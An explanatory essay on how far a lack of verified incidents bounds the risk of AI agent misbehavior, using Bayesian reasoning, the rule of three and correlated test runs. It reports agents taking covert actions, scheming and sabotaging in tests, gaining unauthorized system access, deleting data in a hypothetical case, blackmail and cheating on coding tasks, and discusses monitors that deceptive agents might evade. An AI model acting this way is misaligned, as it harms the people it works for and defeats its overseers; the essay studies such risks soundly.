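# What the absence of observed incidents can and cannot show about autonomous AI misbehavior

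## What "no verified cases" claims

An AI agent is an AI system that can act in the world with limited human oversight. Given a task, it plans, runs commands, reads the results and continues, sometimes for hours, without anyone approving each step. Companies use agents to write software, do research and test computer security. Agents also sometimes do things their users never wanted, such as deleting files or entering a system outside the task. Such an action is misbehavior if it goes against the limits or intentions of the people responsible for the agent. In the public debate over how dangerous this is, a common argument is that agents are safe, or at least not yet dangerous, because they already do a great deal of work and nobody can point to a verified case in which one did serious harm that nobody asked for.

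A transcript is the stored record of an agent's run, including its written reasoning, messages and actions. Transcripts can be very long. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of runs that each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, in which reasoning and actions alternate with no human turn between them. A monitor is a person or program that reviews an agent's actions or reasoning for signs of misbehavior, during the run or after it. An incident is misbehavior that occurs outside a scenario built to provoke it, whether or not anyone notices. It becomes a verified case when records or the responsible organization confirm it. "No verified cases" is therefore a statement about what people have confirmed, but it serves in the argument as a statement about what agents have done.

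### Statements of absence from 2025 and 2026

On 17 September 2025 OpenAI published the results of a study of scheming, which it defines as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. It ran the study with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behavior. In controlled tests, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task, at a rate of 13%, and o4-mini at a rate of 8.7%. But OpenAI wrote in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that it had no evidence that deployed frontier models (the most capable of their day) could suddenly "flip a switch" and begin significantly harmful scheming.

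Each qualifier narrows the claim. "Deployed" excludes models still in the laboratory. "Significantly harmful" excludes simple deceptions, such as pretending to have completed a task, which OpenAI ranks among the most common failures in the same text. "Scheming" excludes harm that an agent does openly, or with no agenda other than its task. OpenAI attributed the absence to models having little opportunity to scheme in ways that could cause significant harm. That opportunity depended on the jobs people were giving models in 2025, and OpenAI expected it to change.

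The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, was published in February 2026 and makes a broader-sounding claim about loss of control, a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The experts judged that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". This is a claim about ability, and a count of incidents would neither establish nor refute it. An agent could break into a company's servers without contradicting the claim, as long as someone could still switch the agent off.

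On 18 June 2026, Google DeepMind released a plan for containing agents that might turn against it. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* reported the company's view that truly dangerous autonomous agents "aren't here yet". The wording is the reporter's, with no definition of "truly dangerous" and no indication of whose agents the company meant. DeepMind had analyzed a million coding-agent tasks, and most of the incidents it flagged came from agents misunderstanding instructions or pursuing a goal too aggressively, rather than deliberately acting against Google. DeepMind had therefore seen misbehavior, but it seems to have thought that no agent was yet both hostile and capable enough to matter.

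None of these speakers claimed that agents never misbehave, though a casual listener could easily think they did. From July 2026 on, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed serious incidents in which agents acted against real systems without authorization. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), sets out these incidents in order. The broad claim that no verified case exists is therefore now false, but narrower claims, about ordinary use or about agents with goals of their own, remain in dispute.

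### What "unprompted" means

Much of that dispute is about what "unprompted" means. The word can mean that nobody asked for the harm, that nobody built the setting to provoke it, or that the agent was pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task.

Whether an incident counts as unprompted can depend on the definition. Suppose an accounting firm tells an agent to move its invoices to a new database by Monday, but the shared disk is too full. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to enter the payroll system, which it was told not to access. It deletes two years of records to free space, then completes the move. The incident is unprompted if the word means that nobody asked for the deletion, or that nobody set the situation up as a trap. It is not unprompted if the word is reserved for agents with goals of their own, because every step served the assigned task.

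If the firm were instead fictitious, and a tester had filled the disk and left the password in the file to see what would happen, still nobody would have asked for the deletion. But anyone who counts only incidents in settings that weren't built to provoke the behavior would count zero.

All of these usages occur in the published record. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes agents that targeted real people during a hacking test "without specific prompting", meaning that no one had told them to. But AISI had given the agents internet access and had the usual safety filters switched off, and it concedes that its design choices enabled the behavior to some degree, so whether the test provoked the behavior is open to argument. METR, an evaluation organization, uses a different criterion. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases, excludes evaluations designed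 to elicit misaligned behavior but includes 18 cases from METR's own tests, which were meant to measure capability.

The narrowest usage appears in Anthropic's assessment of its four incidents. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, but Anthropic found no evidence of "goals beyond the assigned task". The same transcripts therefore contain four cases if unauthorized access is enough to count, and no verified cases if the model must have had such goals. IST likewise interpreted the summer's disclosures as cases of agents fixed on completing a task. Apollo Research had already reported that it found no evidence that the models in its 2025 study with OpenAI proactively pursued longer-term misaligned goals.

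DeepMind's researchers use "unprompted" in another, purely technical sense. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, from May 2026, reports no scheming in any "unprompted" Gemini model. The word labels the arm of the experiment in which the researchers added no text giving the model a hidden goal or urging it to be more goal-directed or more aware of its situation.

An agent's motive helps predict what it will do next, though it matters little to a firm that has lost its payroll records. An agent with a goal of its own would have reason to pursue it across tasks and to hide it, whereas a merely reckless agent has less reason to go on once the task is done. But motive is the hardest of these conditions to establish. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that three of its incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept referring to the real internet as a simulation.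 By September the company had changed its mind. It now thought the reasoning was biased toward that conclusion, and it regretted having inferred so confidently what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. A count of zero is uncertain for the same reason if it depends on inferring motives from transcripts. It is clearer to use "unprompted" only for actions that no user, operator, tester or attacker asked for, and to state the other conditions wherever they matter.

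### From event to verified case

Even if everyone agreed on what the word means, a verified case would still require several steps. Misbehavior has to occur and leave a trace. Someone has to examine the trace, recognize it as misbehavior, and report it, and someone has to confirm the report. If any of these steps fails, the count stays at zero.

If each of the five steps after the event succeeds 80% of the time, the record will hold about a third of all incidents (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If each step succeeds half the time, it will hold one in 32. These rates are only illustrative, but they show that the record can miss most incidents even when each step usually works.

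An incident may leave no recognizable trace. The accounting firm may store no transcripts, and it may mistake the missing payroll records for a disk fault. An agent might also remove the evidence itself. METR notes that none of its 44 incidents involved an agent taking effective steps to disable monitors or erase logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. This is reassuring about those 44 incidents but much less so about agents in general, because an agent that did erase its logs would probably never have made it into the catalogue. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or catch.

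Traces can also go unread. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, but the company identified it only in August, in a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed. The incident was still unidentified when Axios reported DeepMind's view in June, about five months after it happened.

People can see evidence of AI misbehavior without recognizing it. AISI's security team first noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic, which could have meant many things. Only a review of the agent's activity established that it had submitted malicious code to a public software project. At the accounting firm, a technician who sees an administrator's valid password in the login records may well conclude that an administrator logged in.

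Someone must then decide to disclose the incident. Developers know what safety problems arose while they were building a model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of this information remains undisclosed. Two of METR's 44 incidents came from companies that shared them anonymously. The accounting firm may also be reluctant to disclose an incident because of its clients.

Confirmation comes last, and it is worth requiring because a screenshot on social media may be fake and even careful sources can give different figures. AISI lists 19 unsanctioned actions in its incident, while the IST commentary of the same week gives 17. A strict standard keeps errors and fabrications out of the record, but it also excludes true cases that nobody can confirm. Anyone who cites the resulting zero should consider both effects.

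Some of these breaks are easier to repair than others. A company that kept its transcripts can go back and read them, as Anthropic did. If nobody stored a record, later effort will not help much, and the count will stay at zero.

### Three kinds of "none"

Suppose the accounting firm announces that its agents have never entered a system without permission. It could make the same announcement if nobody had ever opened the logs, if an employee had read them and found nothing, or if the firm had first planted ten fake break-ins and the employee had caught nine of them but found no real ones. Only in the third case can the firm estimate the sensitivity of its search, which is the share of real cases the search would find. Its estimate is 90%, assuming real break-ins look like the planted ones.

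For agents in everyday use, "no verified cases" has often meant that hardly anyone was looking. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study that drew on the judgment of practitioners in intelligence, AI safety and governance, describes a significant gap between testing models and monitoring their use after release. Safety work concentrates on laboratory evaluation before release, and no single institution has all the skills needed to monitor for loss of control. Outsiders have begun to search public material, including Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) in *Scheming in the wild*. They started from the concern that behavior seen in tests may not occur in real settings. Tests could therefore overstate the risk as well as understate it, and only a search of real settings can settle the question.

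A null result, meaning a search that finds nothing, is more informative than no search, but how much more depends on how well the search can detect cases. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the available evaluations, scores how well they support loss-of-control scenarios, and finds weak plausibility. It attributes this result to the immaturity of evaluation science and explicitly declines to conclude that the risk is low. Anthropic's searches are a firmer example. After the January incident was discovered, the company ran a far wider scan, which found no further case of similar or worse severity. The scan did find the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it can detect such cases, but four is a small number and the searchers already knew what those incidents looked like.

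DeepMind's tests come closer to a search of known sensitivity. The researchers gave three Gemini models coding tasks in real internal safety codebases, where a hostile model could have tried to weaken the safeguards, for instance while reviewing an upgrade to the program that monitors for scheming. With no added prompt, no model schemed. To check that the tests could detect scheming at all, the researchers instructed one of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to pursue a hidden goal and act with more agency. In every test, it schemed and sabotaged more often than in the baseline condition, so the tests can detect at least some scheming. But this check doesn't measure how often they would detect it, and a model that acts out a goal on instruction may behave differently from one that acquired the goal in training. The null result also applies only to these tasks. *Gram* (2026), the companion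 paper, tested Gemini models in simulated scenarios that gave them an incentive to sabotage, and found misbehavior in about 2–3% of runs.

The same questions apply to AISI's remark that there is "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". AISI investigated its own evaluation runs. It could report only that it knew of no such behavior in ordinary use, and it added that it cannot yet say how likely the behavior is outside a test.

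## When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

How much a finding of "none" should change anyone's mind depends on how likely a finding of "some" would have been. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let H be the hypothesis that a company's fleet of agents misbehaves, and let E be the event that someone reports misbehavior during the year. The prior, P(H), is the probability of H before the year begins. If the year passes without a report, the theorem gives

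P(H | no E) = P(H) × P(no E | H) / P(no E).

Finding no report (no E) lowers the probability that a fleet is misbehaving (H) if and only if misbehavior makes a report more likely. The probability of H falls exactly when P(no E | H) is smaller than P(no E). Since P(no E) is a weighted average over misbehaving and well-behaved fleets, this happens exactly when a report is more likely from a misbehaving fleet than from a well-behaved one.

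The new odds of H are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is P(no E | H) divided by P(no E | not H). A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio near 0 almost rules out misbehavior.

Suppose the prior probability that a fleet misbehaves is 30% and nobody files false reports. Out of 1,000 such fleets, 300 would misbehave. If people report half of those 300, then 850 fleets have no reports, and 150 of the 850 (about 18%) misbehave. This percentage would be very different at other reporting rates.

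| Chance that someone reports a misbehaving fleet | Likelihood ratio of silence | Misbehaving fleets among the silent ones | Probability of misbehavior after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 285 of 985 | 29% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 150 of 850 | 18% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 15 of 715 | 2% |

The company could truthfully announce "no reports" in every row. An estimate of the reporting rate is the most important number for interpreting that announcement.

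If false reports make well-behaved fleets as likely to be reported as misbehaving ones, silence carries no information. Silence can even make misbehavior more likely. Suppose that 30% of fleets misbehave, and that reports arise in 30% of well-behaved fleets, whose agents are clumsy, but in only 10% of misbehaving fleets, whose agents hide what they do. Silence then raises the probability of misbehavior from 30% to about 36%. But a report must then lower it to 12.5%, which few people who find silence suspicious would accept.

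### Missing fossils and small trials

The slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence is therefore false in general, though often nearly true. The philosopher Elliott Sober explored the difference in a 2009 paper, *Absence of evidence and evidence of absence*. He used the law of likelihood, under which evidence favors whichever hypothesis makes that evidence more probable. The law doesn't require prior probabilities, which is useful when people can't agree on them.

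Sober's main example is a fossil intermediate in form between two living species. If evolution is gradual, common ancestry guarantees that intermediate organisms once lived, while separate ancestry only makes it possible. Suppose the chance that they lived is one half under separate ancestry, and that if they did live, the chance of anyone finding a fossil is 1%. Finding one is then twice as probable under common ancestry (1% against 0.5%). Finding none is slightly more probable under separate ancestry (99.5% against 99%), a ratio of only about 1.005.

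If fossils were so common that the chance of finding one rose to 80%, finding none would favor separate ancestry by three to one, because the chance of finding none would be 60% under separate ancestry and 20% under common ancestry. Finding one would still favor common ancestry by only two to one. A better search makes finding none stronger evidence without changing how strong the evidence is when one is found, at least where there are no false discoveries.

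Sober also mentions Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary who used the slogan when no weapons of mass destruction turned up in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. The slogan was a weak defense there because an occupying army can search a country and would probably find large stockpiles before long.

By contrast, suppose every fish in a catch is large, and the question is whether all the fish in the lake are large or only half of them. If the net is too coarse to hold small fish, and fills up either way, the catch would look the same under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, and more catches would not change it. In the same way, a monitor that reads only an agent's messages cannot detect anything the agent does without mentioning it.

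Someone who fails to find an intermediate fossil has usually found other fossils, and Sober argues that the fuller description should replace the bare "none". Similarly, reporting only "no deliberate attacks" would omit the misunderstandings and excess zeal that Google DeepMind found among its coding agents, which are relevant to how the agents might cause harm in future.

The slogan holds almost perfectly in some medical cases. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) object to calling a trial "negative" because the difference between two treatments was not statistically significant, since many trials are too small to detect a real difference. Of 71 trials from 1978–79 without a significant result, only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness.

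One trial they criticize compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. It enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that 1,800 were needed. If the difference the researchers cared about existed, the trial had a 5% chance of producing a significant result. At the usual significance threshold, about 5% of trials produce one even when there is no difference. A non-significant result was thus about 95% likely either way, so its likelihood ratio was about 1. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their data were compatible with a gap in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

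Results that are inconclusive individually can also show a real effect when combined. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks had statistically significant results, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland blame the small trials for a long delay in recognizing the benefit of streptokinase, the main drug. AI developers could repeat the mistake if each has a few ambiguous transcripts, announces that it has no evidence of misbehavior, and never combines its transcripts with those of other developers.

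Brewer (2024), in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, questions whether probability explains how scientists use absences as evidence. Brewer criticizes the view that an absence counts when researchers had a high expectation of finding something. Researchers who study the deep past rarely have that expectation, yet they still appeal to absences. Brewer argues that they do so because an absence gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions. The derivation above still holds, because it requires only that a find be more likely under one hypothesis than the other, even if a find is unlikely overall. But a ratio of 1.005 is too close to 1 to settle anything, and Brewer may well be right that in such cases an absence is most useful for the questions it raises. For a company that has found no break-ins, an obvious question is whether its logs would have recorded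 any.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Before the year begins, nobody knows whether a report will come. The probabilities that would follow from a report and from silence must nevertheless average out to the prior, once each is weighted by its chance of happening:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | no E) × P(no E).

Yudkowsky (2007) named this identity "conservation of expected evidence." In the fleet example with a 50% reporting rate, there is a 15% chance of a report, which would raise the probability of misbehavior to 100%, and an 85% chance of silence, which would lower it to 17.6%. The average of 100% and 17.6%, weighted by those chances, is 30%, which is the prior.

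Anyone who would count an incident as evidence of danger must therefore count its absence as some evidence of safety, though the two can differ greatly in strength. At a 5% reporting rate, a report would raise the probability from 30% to 100%, but there is only a 1.5% chance of one, and no report lowers the probability to about 29%. A person can therefore consistently be alarmed by a single verified break-in and barely reassured by a year without incidents. It would be inconsistent for that person to take no reassurance at all from such a year, unless they think that misbehavior would never come to light.

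Yudkowsky illustrates the error with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Both an evil life and a good one counted as proof of a woman's guilt, because witches were supposed to feign virtue. Yudkowsky also cites Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, who claimed in 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was a sign of a "fifth column", a hidden organization waiting to strike. If that were right, actual sabotage would have been evidence against a fifth column.

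A better argument close to Warren's came up in the discussion of Adam Jermyn's *Smoke without fire is scary*, a post about AI models that may be hiding their ability to deceive. One commenter objected that if deception is evidence of deception, a lack of deception can't also be evidence of it. Another replied that there are more than two possibilities, because a model might be honest, partly effective at deception, or very good at it.

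Each commenter got something right, as a numerical example shows. Suppose a fleet has a 70% chance of being honest, a 20% chance of being deceptive but clumsy, and a 10% chance of being deceptive and skilled. Suppose also that clumsy deception is always detected within a year and skilled deception never is. A year without incidents then rules out clumsy deception, and its 20% is divided between the other two possibilities in proportion to their original probabilities. The probability of honesty rises from 70% to 87.5%, and that of skilled deception rises from 10% to 12.5%. The total probability of deception falls from 30% to 12.5%.

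If only skilled deception could cause a disaster, the year without incidents has made a disaster slightly more probable and misbehavior in general much less probable. Warren might have defended himself this way, by claiming that the lack of small acts of sabotage ruled out only an impatient fifth column. But that lack would not have made a patient fifth column more probable relative to there being none. In the AI example, honesty is seven times as probable as skilled deception both before and after the year without incidents.

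### Is worry about hidden misbehavior unfalsifiable?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky himself of making an unfalsifiable argument. He and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training methods like today's would give AI systems alien preferences, and that sufficiently powerful systems would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and his coauthors reply that millions of people use AI every day and "rarely, if ever" catch it plotting such a thing. They write that a theory whose only testable predictions are about future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable".

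Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated part of this. They argue that developers train a model repeatedly until it sounds friendly, so its friendliness is not much evidence about its goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. They point out that any act of kindness could be part of a plot, but without specific evidence the plot remains implausible.

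Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be right about friendly conversation. If training would produce friendly conversation whatever the model's goals, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a billion more polite replies will not help reveal those goals. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a general problem of inference. Tests yield a finite set of observations, whereas alignment is a hidden property of the system, and a basic question is when the observations can identify that property.

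The cookie example is persuasive because hardly any coworkers are poisoners. The cookies themselves are weak evidence of innocence, since a poisoner would also bring them, and suspecting the coworker would be just as absurd without them. We can estimate that base rate from the long history of offices. AI systems more capable than people have no such history, so the disagreement is about the prior. Yudkowsky and Soares base theirs on an analogy with evolution, which produced human tastes that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues reject the analogy because training adjusts a network far more finely than evolution could adjust a brain, and they point out that models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

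Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that they say fit their theory, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By conservation of expected evidence, if such cases support the theory, a record without them would have to count against it, so the theory is less immune to evidence than the charge implies. The same principle applies to Barnett and colleagues, who answer that the behavior is human rather than alien, and also rare. If they mean that models with and without alien goals would behave this way equally often, then the behavior's rarity is not evidence against alien goals either.

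One can keep believing in hidden misbehavior after any clean record by assuming better concealment, but each added assumption lowers the prior. The Blog of the APA's *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (2020) describes the same move among conspiracy theorists, who can always claim that there are more conspirators or that they are smarter. Suppose again that 30% of fleets misbehave. One in three of these could fool a person reading the logs, one in four of those could also fool an automated monitor, and one in ten of those could also falsify the stored records. The probability that a fleet misbehaves and can do all three starts at 0.25%. If all three checks find nothing, and would have caught every other misbehaving fleet, it rises only to about 0.36%.

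Assuming concealment makes a hypothesis only slightly less plausible, however, when we would expect concealment if the hypothesis were true. A detective who suspects a burglar can easily explain missing fingerprints, because burglars wear gloves. The philosopher Keeley (1999) makes a similar point about conspiracies. Falsifiability is a reasonable demand in natural science, where the object of study doesn't try to mislead investigators, but less so where there is reason to believe that powerful agents are steering the investigation away from the truth, as Richard Nixon and Oliver North did when they were investigated.

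Keeley's exception applies only when there is reason to believe in both a motive and an ability to mislead. For AI agents, the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's o3 sometimes took covert actions in controlled tests, so concealment is plausible. Hiding a whole pattern of behavior from everyone who looks would take far more skill, and METR's catalogue has no example of an agent successfully erasing its logs, though that is weak evidence.

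The worry is easier to test if models learn concealment gradually. Jermyn suggests measuring the abilities that deception requires, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, across models of increasing size. Abilities usually grow with size, so a score that rose and then fell would suggest that the largest models were hiding something. If the score never rose, that would be good evidence against hidden deception, because some model in the series should have been capable enough to try deception but not capable enough to succeed.

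A capable model might anticipate this and let its score level off. Jermyn concedes this and would stop trusting behavioral experiments on models above some level of deceptive ability, whatever the results. That position is consistent as long as it also rules out drawing alarming conclusions from those experiments. If honest and deceptive models are equally likely to produce a clean result, the result is not evidence of either honesty or deception. The case for deception would then have to rest on theory, evidence from weaker models, or examination of a model's internal workings.

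### Selection by survival

Some disasters would leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who estimate the risk of such disasters from history will underestimate it. ("Anthropic" here refers to human observers, not the company.) In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as a huge volcanic eruption strikes with probability P in a given period, and humanity survives it with probability Q. For people who know only that they exist, the probability that it struck is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, this comes to 1/11, so the true probability is 5.5 times the survivors' estimate. As Q approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit, and they conclude that we should have no confidence in history as a guide to events that would certainly cause human extinction.

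Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this neglects a base rate. Survivors who already know that the true chance of an eruption is 1/2 should expect to find eruptions in their past at a rate of 1/11. But survivors who are trying to estimate the true chance from the eruptions they find must also count their own survival as evidence, since long survival is more likely where eruptions are rare.

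Suppose 11 periods have included one eruption, which wasn't fatal, and the true chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11. Surviving all 11 periods favors the lower chance by about 280 to 1. Given survival, finding an eruption in only one of the 11 periods favors the higher chance by about 4 to 1. Overall, the evidence favors the lower chance by about 72 to 1. Getting one head in 11 coin flips would favor a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by exactly the same amount, even though nobody's survival depends on the flips.

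Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and knows everything about Earth's history that Jack does. Jill, unlike Jack, could have discovered a fatal eruption in Earth's past, but they have the same relevant evidence and should reach the same estimate. Thomas acknowledges that the argument relies on a disputed assumption about how to reason when a chance event affects how many people exist. But it is hard to reject his basic point that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that this evidence is no weaker because they could not easily have had different evidence.

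The anthropic shadow has very little bearing on the incidents on record for AI agents. Ćirković and colleagues apply it only to hazards that could have destroyed our species or its predecessors. When an agent deletes a firm's payroll, or even ruins the firm, people survive to report it, so the shadow could matter only for a disaster on the scale of extinction. If Thomas is right, people can count their survival as evidence even about that risk, but it is evidence about the systems that have existed so far and tells us little about more capable ones.

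Ordinary survivorship bias is a more practical concern. Thomas describes a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and observes that none has had a fatal heart attack. His way of choosing them guaranteed that result. If he had picked the ten at random in their youth and all had reached 100, that would have been much stronger evidence for the diet. A survey of agents still in use has the same flaw as the group of centenarians, because companies tend to withdraw agents that cause trouble. Following every agent from the day of its release would avoid this bias.

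## How far zero events can bound a rate

Suppose a company follows its agents from the day of release, reads the transcript of every run, misses nothing, and finds no misbehavior in 10,000 runs. The true rate is unlikely to be very high, but it could still be above zero, since a rare event may not occur in that many runs. A short calculation gives an upper bound on the rate, assuming that the runs are independent and that nothing changes between them. Real fleets of agents seldom satisfy either condition.

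### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that an agent misbehaves on any one task. The chance that n independent tasks are all clean is then (1 − p)^n. When p is low this chance is high, and a clean record is no surprise. The chance falls as p rises, and by convention the ceiling is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

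p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who read of operations with no complications or who have not yet had a disaster themselves. They give it for samples of more than 30. With 10 cases and no events, the exact bound is 26% and the rule gives 30%, but with 100 cases the two differ by only about 0.05 percentage points. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50% confidence 0.7.

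For the company with 10,000 clean tasks, the ceiling is 3 in 10,000. If its agents then perform a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 300 cases of misbehavior a day, or about one every five minutes.

The "95%" in the rule describes the method, not the probability that this company's rate is below the ceiling. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report on self-driving cars, explains that once the data are in, the true rate either lies within the calculated range or doesn't. The method guarantees that, over many repetitions, at least 95% of the calculated ranges will contain the true rate. This guarantee doesn't hold for published ranges if people publish selectively. Suppose 100 companies each run 10,000 tasks with agents whose true rate is slightly above 3 in 10,000. About five will see no incidents. If only those five announce their results, every published ceiling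 will be too low.

The true rate could be a thousand times lower than the ceiling, so the ceiling is not an estimate of it either. Treating it as one causes trouble when people combine several ceilings. Suppose an agent uses ten tools on every task, and testers have run each tool 1,000 times without a problem. Each tool has a ceiling of 0.3%, and adding these up implies that as many as 3% of tasks could go wrong. But if all ten tools were at their ceilings, the chance of seeing no problems in any of the tests would be 0.05^10, or about one in 10 trillion. Calculating a single ceiling for all ten tools together gives 0.3% for the whole task. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies this compounding pessimism as a main shortcoming of the rule of three.

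Statistics software may also give a higher upper bound for the same data. A 95% confidence interval normally leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With zero events, no error is possible at the lower end, so the interval actually has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains, and its upper end is about 3.7/n.

### Predicting the next run

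Companies usually want to know how likely the next stretch of work is to be clean, and for that they need a prior probability for each possible value of p. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which makes every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean tasks, Bayes' theorem turns it into the density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. Averaging (1 − p)^m over that density gives the chance that the next m tasks will also be clean:

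(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After n clean tasks, the chance that the next one will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century when considering how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow. By the same reasoning, the chance that the next n tasks will all be clean is about one half. After 10,000 clean tasks, there is therefore about a 50% chance that the next 10,000 will all be clean, but only about a 1% chance that the next million will be.

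Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for software that runs continuously. If nothing is known about the failure rate beforehand, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). An observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

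With a uniform prior, we can say that p has a 95% probability of being below about 3/n. But the uniform prior also implies a 50% chance, before any testing, that an agent misbehaves on more than half of its tasks, which hardly anyone believes. Other priors lead to very different predictions from the same 10,000 clean tasks.

| Prior for the misbehavior rate | Chance the next 10,000 tasks are clean | Chance the next million are clean |
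|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 50% | 1% |
| Jeffreys prior, with more weight near 0 and 1 | 71% | 10% |
| 50% exactly zero, 50% uniform | over 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 50% exactly zero, 50% one in 50,000 | 92% | 55% |

Statisticians call both the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior "noninformative", but their predictions for the next million tasks differ by a factor of ten. The record looks almost conclusive under the third prior only because the alternative to a perfect agent is so implausible. An agent with a rate drawn evenly from 0 to 1 would almost certainly have misbehaved within 10,000 tasks. In the last row, the alternative is an agent that misbehaves once in 50,000 tasks, which would have an 82% chance of a clean record, so the record does little to rule it out. Putting 50% on a rate of exactly zero is also hard to justify now that several developers have disclosed incidents.

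*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using a prior that represents what people actually know, because noninformative priors can give conflicting results when there are no events. It advises being "candid" rather than "conservative", since a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. But the conclusion may then depend almost entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing and ask what an observer must have believed beforehand to give it even odds of lasting another million hours. Under one prior that produces this result, the software already has a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test begins, and the test raises that only to 50%.

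### Many runs in few environments

Runs of an agent are often alike. Suppose the 10,000 clean tasks took place in ten environments, such as ten companies' computer systems, with 1,000 runs in each. If only one system has an administrator's password in an old file, the password is present in all 1,000 of that system's runs, and the other 9,000 runs provide no evidence about what the agent would do if it found one.

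Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs in the same environment are no more alike than two runs in different ones, and 1 if all runs in an environment turn out the same way. With N runs in total and k in each environment, the effective sample size is approximately

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, so the 10,000 runs provide about as much information as 99 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.03% to about 3%. At a million tasks a day, zero observed incidents would be compatible with 30,000 cases of misbehavior a day, rather than 300.

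Suppose that 26% of environments contain an exposed password, that the agent misuses it on 13% of runs there, and that it never misbehaves elsewhere. The overall rate is then 3.4%, and ρ is about 0.1. If testers choose ten environments at random, there is a 5% chance that none has an exposed password (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). In that case the testers would see no misbehavior however many times they ran the agent, so adding environments helps far more than adding runs.

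| Environments | Runs in each | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.1) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 99 | 3% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 3% |
| 100 | 100 | 917 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5,263 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |

The correction is rough. If misbehavior rates varied smoothly between environments, following a beta distribution, the same correlation and number of environments would give a ceiling of about 0.7% instead of 3%. The company also can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because every run had the same outcome. It would have to use something that does vary, such as minor rule-breaking or the record of an earlier model.

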